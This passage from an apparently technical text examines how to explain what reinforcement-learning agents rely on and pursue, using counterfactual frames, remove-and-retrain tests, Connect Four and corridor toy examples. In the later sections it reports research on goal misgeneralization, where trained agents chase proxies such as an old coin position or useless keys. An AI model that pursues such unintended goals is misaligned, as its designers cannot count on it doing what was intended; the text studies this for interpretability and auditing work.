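- Converting the new frame back should restore the original, which discourages needless changes.

The table shows how often each agent chose the intended action on the redrawn frame. The Pac-Man agents learned from different rewards, and the Space Invaders agents are the two from the earlier study.

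| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, reward for power pills only | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, reward for survival | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, ship invisible | 17% | 53% |

The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so GANterfactual-RL does far better than chance. But for 30% to 54% of its frames, and at least 72% of those from the older method, the agent doesn't take the action given in the caption. A statement like "the agent would go right if this ghost were gone" will therefore often be false. An investigator can catch these cases by running the agent on each new frame and discarding the failures.

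Part of the failure rate probably comes from the discriminator, which learns to imitate the agent's choices. The generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator matches to the intended action, but the agent may choose a different action if the discriminator has imitated it poorly. How the recorded frames are prepared also affects the success rate, which fell from 59% to 45% for the first Pac-Man agent when Huber and colleagues didn't remove duplicates or balance the actions.

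In a user study, people saw five frames from each Pac-Man agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning up to one point per agent. The average score was 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The improvement over no explanation is substantial, but the researchers excluded people who never looked at the redrawn frames, and 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group were left out of the analysis, compared with none in the group without explanations. The remaining 23 may therefore have been more attentive than the people who saw no explanations.

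The explanations didn't help people choose the better agent for a given task, such as surviving longest. They also didn't leave people more satisfied, and some complained about visual flaws in the frames.

### What a good fill puts back

A realistic fill avoids grey squares and impossible codes, but like every conditional fill, it can restore what the investigator wanted to remove, and a better generator restores it more completely. Just as the arrow revealed the hidden coin in the corridor, the position of the opponent's paddle would let a good generator infer where to repaint an erased ball.

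Chang and colleagues' own check shows how easy this is to overlook. They hid random pixels, filled the gaps and judged each fill by how confident the classifier remained in the original label. The generative networks did best, perhaps because their pictures contained fewer strange edges or because they had redrawn the missing parts of the object. The check can't distinguish between these explanations because either would raise the score.

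Searching for the smallest supporting region can point to the wrong object. For the Pong agent that steers by the opponent's paddle and ignores the ball, a mask that preserves the action has to keep the agent's own paddle and something that determines the opponent's height. It could keep the opponent's paddle, but the ball covers fewer pixels, and a generator that has learned how the two move together will redraw the opponent beside it. The search therefore keeps the ball, and the map wrongly suggests that this agent relies on it, as most people would expect a sensible player to do.

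Searching for a region to delete is safer here because the search can hide the ball and the opponent together and show that the pair matters. It still can't show which of them the agent uses.

Counterfactual states lead to the same problem in a different way. Suppose the coin and the arrow both point right, and for each of three corridor agents we look for the smallest change that makes it prefer left.

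| P(right) | Any corridor allowed | Only corridors like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| σ(4x₁) | move the coin | move the coin and the arrow |
| σ(4x₂) | reverse the arrow | move the coin and the arrow |
| σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) | move the coin and the arrow | move the coin and the arrow |

If the search can use any corridor, its results show what each agent relies on. But the coin and the arrow always agree in the agents' recorded observations. If a GAN is trained on those observations, its discriminator would classify a mismatch as fake, so the generator learns to move both, and all three agents get the same explanation.

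Generators sometimes produce combinations that never occurred in training, so a real system might produce the informative corridor by chance. But that would be a failure of realism, and nobody could rely on it happening.

### When the generator gets the picture wrong

Olson and colleagues show a frame from the submarine game Seaquest in which the generator was supposed to move the submarine. It drew a submarine in the new place but left another in the old one, although no frame in its training data contained two. We can't tell from the agent's response to this frame what it would do if its only submarine were elsewhere.

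An error like this is easy to spot, but a missing small object is more likely to mislead. The generator sometimes lost the shots in Space Invaders, because a few pixels contribute little to its training error. Ignoring errors on pixels that were already nearly right reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. If a shot vanishes by accident, a viewer will naturally conclude that the agent would have acted differently without it. Olson and colleagues mention that this could matter in Pong, where the small object is the ball.

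An investigator could measure such accidents by having the generator produce a frame that leads to the action the agent has already chosen. A perfect generator would return the original frame, so anything that changes or disappears is an error, and the investigator learns which objects to distrust.

Motion causes a further problem because the Atari agents in both studies receive four frames at a time, but the generators produce only one. To test a redrawn frame, Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it, so the agent received a scene in which nothing moves, even though the picture may look ordinary to a person. Four identical frames are rare once a game is under way, so some of the changed actions in the table of success rates could be reactions to the standstill. Comparing them with the agent's action on four copies of the original frame would help separate the effect of the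 standstill from the effect of the redrawing.

### Realistic but out of reach

Even a flawless picture can show a state that the game never reaches. In Space Invaders, a formation with a gap directly above an alien looks normal, but a shot from below would have hit the lower alien first.

*RACCER* (2023) avoids such states by searching the game instead of generating images. It tries sequences of actions from the current state to find a state in which the agent would choose the action in question. It gives priority to states that are few steps away and that the agent's own policy would be likely to reach. In two small grid games, its counterfactual states were easier to reach than those of other methods and more often led to the intended action. People who saw its explanations also predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who saw GANterfactual-RL's.

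The search needs a copy of the environment that it can run forward. *RACCER* searches only possible futures, which suits a user who wants to know how to get a different decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a later variant that goes back several steps and changes the agent's past actions to show how the present could have turned out differently.

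Using only reachable states avoids impossible scenes but does not separate correlated features. In ordinary Pong, even a long search will hardly ever find a state with the ball at the top and the opponent at the bottom. The researchers who froze the opponent had to change the game's rules to separate the two positions.

A generated frame can still suggest which change to try. If it shows the Pac-Man agent taking the direct route once a ghost is gone, an investigator with access to the game state can move the ghost, let the game render the scene and watch where the agent goes. The same kind of test works outside games. Huber and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that takes a detour because a worker is standing in the way. To check that explanation, someone can ask the worker to step aside and send the robot on the same errand again.

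## Does training on incomplete observations solve the problem?

The remedies so far change what the agent receives but not the agent itself. Another option is to change the training so that observations with gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Some researchers train a new model that never receives the feature, then compare its performance with the original's. Others train a single model on observations with random gaps, so that it learns to work with any part missing, and then explain that model.

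### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues evaluate saliency methods with a test they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They use a method to rank the pixels of every photograph in the training and test sets, then replace the highest-ranked pixels, between 10% and 90% of the total, with the average colour. They train five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered photographs and measure their accuracy. If the method ranks pixels well, the networks should do badly, because the pixels they needed are gone.

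They ran the test on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, and usually did worse than random. Without retraining, these three methods had appeared to work. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute maps for many noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

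*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that ROAR also has a weakness by blurring the maps before the test. Blurring a map without using the network can't add information about the network, but a standard blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter did so in 74.

This is probably because a blurred map removes pixels in solid blocks. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was missing, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was missing. Neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered gaps, but not for a bird's missing head. A better ROAR score may therefore depend more on the shape of the removed areas than on what the map reveals about the network.

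### What a new model can and can't show

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

This inference is reasonable because a model that ignores a feature can't do better than the best possible model without it. So if the original clearly outperforms well-trained models that were trained without the feature, the original must be using it.

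If the new model does just as well without the feature, the task can be done without it, but the original model may still depend on it. In the Pong decision-tree experiments, agents could learn to play just as well without the opponent's position, but the performance of agents trained with it collapsed when it was removed.

In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025), an agent trained to control a simulated humanoid robot without readings of mass, inertia and force eventually outperformed an agent trained with all the readings. This shows that velocity and the other remaining readings were enough to learn the task. It doesn't show that the omitted readings are harmful, because the two agents also learned by different methods. Only tests on the agent with full readings can show whether it used the forces.

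### A robot trained without instructions

The same mistake is easy to make with robots that follow written instructions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot policy trained on camera images, without ever seeing the instructions, with a policy trained on both. The comparison used 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

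| Tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In RoboCasa, the policy without instructions did almost as well because the task is usually obvious from the scene. If the training data contain a cabinet only when the task is to open it, a robot that sees a cabinet doesn't need an instruction to open it. Lian and colleagues go further and conclude that standard policies often ignore language.

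The 44.6% doesn't show that the ordinary policy ignores its instructions, because it comes from a policy that never received any. The ordinary policy could be using its instructions, the scene, or both, and all three would give similar results when the scene and instruction always match.

The last row of the table even counts against the stronger claim. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene comes with several different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The policy succeeded 97.4% of the time there, which it could not have done if it ignored its instructions. The researchers trained one policy on all four LIBERO groups together, so the same policy scored 97.8% in the Spatial scenes. It may still ignore its instructions in those scenes, but we can't tell from the comparison.

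Lian and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let ℓ be the instruction, v the scene and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, which is close to 0 if the scene reveals the instruction. They infer that a policy trained on such data can't learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already conveys.

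The inequality is correct, but it describes how often things occur together in the data, not what the network computes. In the corridor, we can treat the coin as the scene and the arrow as the instruction. The arrow always points to the coin in training, so it adds no information and both sides of the inequality are 0. Yet the policy σ(4x₂) follows the arrow and never uses the coin.

A direct test would be to keep the scene fixed, give the original policy a different instruction that also makes sense in that scene, and record what the robot does.

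### Training one model with random gaps

The alternative is to train the model on incomplete inputs before anyone tries to explain it. Hase and colleagues, who argue that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs mislead readers, call their version *Counterfactual Training*. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. They remove words at random because computing real explanations during training would take too long.

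Training this way reduced accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. The largest drop was from 58.8% to 57.4%, and on one dataset accuracy rose very slightly. The choice of fill made almost no difference to these models, although it had made a large difference to ordinary ones.

The explanations, however, scored worse. One measure is *comprehensiveness*, the drop in the model's confidence when the words an explanation ranks highest are removed. With one search method, this drop shrank from 55.8 points to 31.6 on a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues attribute ordinary models' higher scores to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes confidence to an extreme. That is plausible, but the training may also have taught the model to answer from whatever words remain, in which case part of the change is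 a real difference in what the two models rely on.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of missing text. They leave half of each batch intact and hide between 0% and 100% of the words in the other half. They also check whether the model treats an altered text as familiar by comparing the network's internal activity on that text with its activity on other texts that have random gaps. They point out that this test can detect an unfamiliar input but can never prove that an input is familiar.

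On these models, explanation methods that hide words generally did better than methods based on gradients. The test may favour the methods that hide words because it hides words too, but the models had at least learned to handle text with hidden words.

### Connect Four with hidden colours

The most relevant experiment for agents is the Connect Four study by Wäldchen and colleagues. The game is played on a grid seven squares wide and six high, and the first player to get four pieces in a line wins. The researchers hide the colours of some pieces but always show the agent which squares are occupied. The agent can therefore tell which moves are legal, and the missing information affects only how good its moves are.

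The game also suits the experiment because hiding the colours of pieces removes more information than hiding random pixels in a photograph. A network can often guess a hidden pixel from its neighbours, but the colours of neighbouring pieces are less closely related. The agents also have no memory, so they can't recall a colour from an earlier turn.

All three agents learned by playing against themselves. At each turn, the program picked a random share of the pieces, up to a fixed maximum, and hid their colours. The maximum was zero for the full-information agent, half of the pieces for the 50% agent and all of them for the 100% agent.

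To measure how much playing strength the agents lost through this training, the researchers let each agent see every colour and play 1,000 games against a program that simulates many possible continuations before each move. The program plays better the more continuations it simulates. The researchers also had two perfect players complete a game of 41 moves, and counted how many of those moves each agent would have chosen.

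| Agent | Wins, 500 simulations | Wins, 1,000 | Wins, 2,000 | Perfect moves chosen, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| 50% | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| 100% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training with up to half of the colours hidden reduced the agent's share of wins against the program with 1,000 simulations from 93.6% to 66.0%. This is a much larger drop than the 0.7 points for text classifiers. One reason may be that a single weak move can lose a game, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't affect its later answers. The 50% agent still played well enough that the researchers could not beat it, and they used it for most of their later comparisons.

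### Finding the three pieces that win

With an agent that accepts missing colours, an investigator can compute Shapley values without inventing a fill. The payout for a set of visible colours S is simply

v(S) = P(a* | board with only the colours in S)

where a* is the move the agent prefers on the full board. Wäldchen and colleagues estimated the values by revealing the colours in about 26,500 random orders, enough to put each value within 0.01 of the truth with 99% probability.

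To check the results, they collected 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. Such a move completes a line with three pieces already on the board, so a good explanation should rank those three highest. The agent probably relies on these pieces, since it found the winning move 99% of the time and whether the move wins depends on exactly their colours, though it could in principle spot the winning column in some other way.

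Shapley sampling found two or more of the three pieces on at least 75% of the boards if the researchers counted only the orders in which at least half of the colours were already visible when a piece's turn came. This restriction limits the 50% agent to inputs like those it was trained on, but the Shapley values no longer add up to the total change in output.

Counting every order made the results worse, even for the 100% agent, which had trained with any number of colours hidden. When more than half the colours were hidden, its move probabilities were essentially random on many boards.

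### Why familiar gaps can still give random answers

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this happens because the best move becomes poorly defined when an agent knows very little. If no move is clearly better than another, the training rewards don't determine which one the agent should prefer. Their training included a small bonus for spreading probability evenly over the moves, but it was apparently too weak to have much effect.

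The corridor shows the same problem exactly. Suppose we train an agent with both the coin and the arrow hidden, and it goes right with probability p. The coin is on each side equally often, so the agent reaches it with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. It may have met this observation a million times, but the reward gives it no reason to settle on 0.5 rather than 0.02 or 0.98. Agents B and C gave arbitrary answers to a missing coin because they had never trained with one. This agent can give an arbitrary answer after plenty of practice.

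Shapley values depend heavily on these answers. In a random order, a piece's turn comes in the first half about half the time, so about half of the comparisons use boards with most colours hidden. Each of these comparisons adds noise to the result.

Wäldchen and colleagues propose training the agent to estimate values instead of choosing moves directly. An agent that can't see any colours can still learn that it has, for example, a 50% chance of winning, so the right answer stays well defined. For classifiers, they suggest an "I don't know" option that earns more than a wrong answer. They tested neither idea in this study.

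### A tournament between explanations

The researchers also had explanation methods compete in games. Each team consisted of a masker and a player. The masker saw the whole board, applied its method to the 50% agent's preferred move and passed on only the half of the colours that the method ranked highest. The player, always the same 50% agent, then chose a move using only those colours. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

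Three methods tied for first place: guided backpropagation, a search for a small set of colours that preserves the agent's choice, and DeepShap, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass through the network. Plain gradients and two other backward-pass methods came next. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the board, came last.

Shapley sampling was not among the entrants, but it had already done worse than several of these faster methods at finding the three winning pieces. DeepShap, guided backpropagation and even plain gradients found them considerably more often. This is surprising because the faster methods are rules of thumb without the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive.

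The random outputs on nearly colourless boards are probably part of the reason. Shapley values also average a piece's effect over boards on which many other colours are hidden, while the check is about which pieces matter on the complete board. A method that starts from the complete board has an advantage on this check, even if its rules are crude.

The tournament is also limited because it rewards a masker for showing the player colours that lead to a good move, and these need not be the colours that led the agent to that move. The search for a small sufficient set often found pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason than the three winning pieces. It tied for first in the tournament, although it did only moderately well at finding those three.

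How well guided backpropagation performs depends on the test. It did no better than random in ROAR, and its saliency maps barely changed when researchers scrambled a classifier's weights, but it was among the best methods in Connect Four. These results don't contradict one another, because the networks and inputs were very different, but they suggest that a ranking of methods based on photographs may not hold for agents.

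### Interventions that training supports

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned the demand for familiar gaps into a definition in August 2026. They call an explanation *faithful* relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict what each intervention does. If Δ is the actual change in output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
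- **Validity:** training supports the interventions, which means that the model trained on the altered inputs or that its training explicitly regulated how it responds to them.

Their own language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for hidden words because it learned by filling in masked text. It scored within about 10% of the average for similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also contains a layer of named concepts, so these figures don't isolate how much training on masked text lowers performance.

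The definition explains what went wrong with agent B in the corridor. Overwriting the coin's side with 0 lowered B's probability of going right by 0.98, and the score was also 0.98, so the two match exactly. But B never trained with a 0, so the intervention isn't valid.

However, validity in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for claims about reliance. The 100% agent in Connect Four had trained on boards with every colour hidden and still gave nearly random answers on them. Conversely, the corridor agents never saw an arrow pointing away from the coin in training, so the definition would rule out the most informative test we have. It would also rule out the Pong opponent that stands still. These interventions are useful because someone can run a game in which the agent meets the altered scene, even if it never did in training.

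### Is it still the same agent?

The main objection to training on incomplete observations is that it produces a different agent, so an explanation of the new agent may be wrong about the original. How serious this is depends on who wants the explanation.

A developer who has yet to train an agent can include gaps in its observations from the start and then deploy that agent, so the explanation describes the agent in use. ROAR lacks this advantage because, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out, it tests a retrained model and not the deployed one. However, an agent trained with gaps performs worse, and the Connect Four results suggest that the loss can be large.

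An auditor who receives a finished agent doesn't have this option. Training it further would change the policy under investigation and might remove the fault the auditor is looking for. For example, a Pong agent that follows its opponent would have to learn to watch the ball if training often hid the opponent.

The auditor could leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to predict its actions from incomplete observations, so that the agent itself never receives one. Covert and colleagues list several such methods, and the approximate version of SVERL is another. But with the usual training objectives, the second network learns to produce the output that a conditional fill would give, so an arrow that the agent ignores still gets credit.

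Training the agent itself on gaps doesn't avoid this difficulty. Suppose we train a corridor agent in which the coin or the arrow is sometimes missing. It can earn the most reward by using whichever one it can see, for example with

P(right) = σ(4x₁ + 4(1 − x₁²)x₂)

When the coin is visible, the second term is 0 and the agent follows the coin, exactly as agent A does. When the coin is hidden, the agent follows the arrow. The table compares the two agents in a corridor with the coin on the right. The arrow also points right unless otherwise noted.

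| What the agent receives | P(right), agent A | P(right), agent trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and arrow | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Coin hidden | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Arrow hidden | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Arrow reversed | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Coin and arrow both on the left | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two agents act alike in every corridor where nothing is hidden, including those where the arrow is wrong, so they rely on the same feature there. But when the coin is hidden to measure its importance, it scores 0.48 for agent A and 0 for the agent trained with gaps. The second agent has practised with a hidden coin, so the 0 is not a reaction to an unfamiliar input. It correctly shows that this agent can manage without the coin when the arrow is there to replace it. It does not mean that the agent ignores a visible coin, because the agent turns left if the coin moves to the left, wherever the arrow points.

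Once an auditor has tested whether a retrained agent can stand in for the original, the auditor no longer needs the stand-in. The test could compare how the two agents behave, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes that separate correlated features, and similar behavior would be good evidence that they rely on the same things. But this comparison involves moving the coin, reversing the arrow and watching where the original agent goes, so it already tests the original directly.

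## When does removal show what the agent values?

Suppose the auditor has run these tests and found that the original corridor agent relies on the coin and not on the arrow. This still doesn't show that the agent values the coin, which could have any of three roles:

- It could be the agent's *goal*, the thing the agent acts to reach.
- It could be a *cue to a goal*. The agent may be heading for something else, such as an exit, that has always been next to the coin.
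- It could be a *cue to where the agent is*. Perhaps a coin on the right has always meant that the agent was in the east wing of a building, where its usual route turns right.

The policy could be σ(4x₁) in every case, so a more accurate measure of reliance would not distinguish these roles. It can't even distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that avoids it. Suppose we train the agent to go to the end that doesn't have the coin, until its policy is σ(−4x₁). With the coin on the right, it goes left with probability 0.982. Overwriting the coin's side with 0 lowers this to 0.5, so the coin scores 0.48, the same as for the agent that walks towards it. Moving the coin to the other side changes the probability by 0.96 for both agents.

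SVERL separates a feature's effect on the agent's behaviour from its effect on the reward that follows, but a mere cue can have both effects.

### Three changes to the corridor

An investigator can narrow down the coin's role by removing it, making the agent choose between it and the arrow, and changing what the agent gets for reaching it.

| Change | What the agent does | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
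| Take the coin away | Goes left or right equally often | It probably relied on the coin, in any of the three roles |
| Take the coin away | Goes where the arrow points | It can manage with the arrow alone |
| Put coin and arrow on opposite sides | Goes to the arrow's end | The coin it observes is not guiding it |
| Put coin and arrow on opposite sides | Goes to the coin's end | The coin guides it, as a goal or as a cue |
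| Pay for the end without the coin, and retrain | Switches ends | Training had favoured the coin for the reward it brought |
| Pay for the end without the coin, and retrain | Keeps going to the coin | It may value the coin for itself, or it may not have learned enough yet |

Removing the coin is the least informative change, because an agent that values coins then has no particular place to go, and nothing it does would count as pursuing a coin. The resulting observation is also off-distribution, as it was for agents B and C.

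When the coin is on the right and the arrow points left, an agent that follows the coin goes right with probability 0.982, one that follows the arrow does so with probability 0.018, and one that weighs them equally does so with probability 0.5.

The investigator should then let the run continue. If the coin is only halfway along the corridor and the agent runs past it to the end, the agent was only using the coin to tell which way to go. If the agent follows the arrow to the empty end, it might still be looking for the coin. This is more plausible if it turns round when it finds nothing there.

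Changing the reward requires a control, because further training can alter a policy for other reasons. A second copy of the agent should train for just as long with the old reward. The training may need to be long, because at first the agent goes to the end without the coin in only about one run in 56 and may be slow to discover the new reward there.

### Would the policy adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. This test is much like the change of payoff.

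Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse could learn this over repeated trials, it would switch to going left. It would also switch if the ice made it slip three times out of four.

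The mouse adapts to both changes, but it values only the cheese for its own sake. To show this, Kenton and colleagues imagine making the mouse equally likely to eat the cheese wherever it stands. It would then have no reason to adapt to the ice, so it valued its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

We can run the same test with the coin. We give the agent the same reward in every run, whether or not it reaches the coin, and then swap the controls so that "right" moves it left. A system that valued coins for themselves would relearn the controls to keep reaching them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the agent no reason to do this, since it wouldn't increase the reward, so by this test the coin was only a means to reward.

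However, the result would be the same for an agent that follows the arrow, because the same training process produced it. The test shows what the training process optimises, not what a particular policy pursues.

Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

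A frozen policy can adapt if its observation includes the payoff. Suppose a third number, x₃, is +1 when the coin pays and −1 when the other end pays. An agent with P(right) = σ(4x₁x₃) changes direction as soon as the payoff changes. One could call this adapting or a single fixed policy with one more input.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If a model of the corridor leaves out the reward, for example, the method will label reaching the coin as something the agent values for its own sake. Their proof that the method finds the right labels also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which real training does not guarantee.

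Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness in a frozen policy by behaviour alone. They ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is heading for some goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they invented one path that led efficiently to the goal's former location and another that wandered because the agent had started from an unfamiliar square. The probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for the first and 0.07 for the second.

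This definition suits our question better, because it allows a finished policy to have a goal, even the wrong one. But Kenton and colleagues object that it doesn't work in very simple settings. The corridor agent makes only one choice, left or right, which is too little behavior to tell a goal from a rule. An investigator needs longer runs in changed surroundings, and several research groups have done them.

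### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a real version of the corridor. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained ran past the moved coin while still avoiding enemies and obstacles. If they had stumbled about, we could have learned little about their goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tried something close to removal. They averaged the value estimate over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, and found no discernible difference. This rules out the coin as an important influence on the predicted reward. It doesn't show what the agent was heading for, so they also needed the test with the passable wall.

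An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. So even when the target has been moved, reaching it is evidence of a goal only if the agent does so more often than it would by accident.

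Small changes to the training levels can produce an agent that goes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. On ordinary levels, these agents would be hard to tell apart from those that ignore the coin.

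Two more experiments by Langosco and colleagues show other ways a goal can differ from what the designers intended. In one, an agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent acted as if keys were valuable in themselves, although in training they had only been useful for opening chests.

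In the other experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Removing the yellow line in training would have shown that the agent relied on it, but not that almost any yellow object might work in its place.

### Cheese in the wrong part of the maze

An agent can also pursue something in some circumstances and ignore it in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. The researchers then put it elsewhere and kept the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged.

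The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others, it went towards the old corner. The researchers used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, and they were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the distances help but leave much unexplained.

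Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the length of the path. This would be odd for an agent that plans routes, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away, but it makes sense if the agent responds to cheese that appears nearby. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. One could also describe the agent as having a habit of heading for the corner, which nearby cheese can interrupt. Under either description, the agent keeps pursuing the cheese through some changes in circumstances but not others, so it values cheese only to a degree.

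They also changed the network's internal activity rather than the observation, comparing an intervention similar to removing the cheese with one similar to moving it. For the removal, they measured how one layer's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted this difference while the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often acted as if it had not seen any.

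To move the cheese signal, they identified 11 of the layer's 128 channels that were active at the cheese's position and replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

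Subtracting the cheese signal shows that it influences the agent. Relocating the signal shows more, because the agent goes where the signal indicates, as we would expect if the channels represented a destination. But this gave only partial control over the agent. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

### Looking inside a learned reward

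Examining the reward might seem easier than examining the policy. Designers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a network to compute one, then train an agent to maximise its output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to such networks. They argue that a goal may be much simpler than the means of reaching it, just as a passenger can predict that a taxi will arrive at the airport but not which turns it will take.

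Their simplest network learned the reward for a small grid world, where the agent gets 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. A gradient map suggested that the network used only the picture after each move. The researchers guessed that it was checking whether a goal block was still visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this guess with pictures made by hand:

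- With no goal block anywhere, the output was close to 1, though the correct reward was 0.
- With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, though the correct reward was 1.
- With many goal blocks, the output was negative.

Removing the goal therefore raised the learned reward. Someone who classified objects as good or bad by the sign of the change would have called the goal bad.

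Yet agents trained on this reward still learned to go to the goal. In a new version of the game with two goals, they did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's output in that version was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The best policy depends on how outcomes compare, so multiplying every reward by a large positive number would change the outputs without changing that policy.

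Michaud and colleagues describe a situation in which the flaw would matter. If touching some object made all the goal blocks vanish, the learned reward would favour touching it, even though the true reward would be 0. They didn't run this experiment, but it is the right kind of test because it changes an action's consequences.

They found a similar gap between output and behaviour in Seaquest. Blurring showed that the learned reward depended most on the score display, and removing the display from the game made the learned reward's output very noisy. The table gives the true game reward that agents earned after training with each kind of reward.

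| Seaquest | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display lowered the scores of agents with the learned reward by 24% and those of agents with the true reward by 47%. The most salient part of the picture was evidently not essential for teaching an agent to play. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps detect major differences between reward functions but also many irrelevant ones. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), which names their study as the closest earlier work, compares whole trajectories instead of single pictures.

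### Robots that reach for the usual place

The most recent removal and relocation tests use robot arms that follow written instructions. Most of these robots learn by copying demonstrations, not from reward, so experimenters have no reward to change. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain the robots on demonstrations of different behaviour. We can still ask what their movements are aimed at.

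In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, on which the robots succeed more than 90% of the time. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

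These individual examples show that the arm can carry out the movement without the bottle, but not how often this happens. A person can also reach for their glasses on the bedside table in the dark, but would pick them up from the floor if they saw them there. To find out whether the robot would also adjust its reach, someone has to move the bottle to a different place where the robot can see it.

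When Zhou and colleagues moved the object, the arm went to the object's old position. Two of the three models they tested failed completely once the object was more than about 0.2 simulator length units from its usual position. The third, π0.5, managed distances of up to about 0.4 units.

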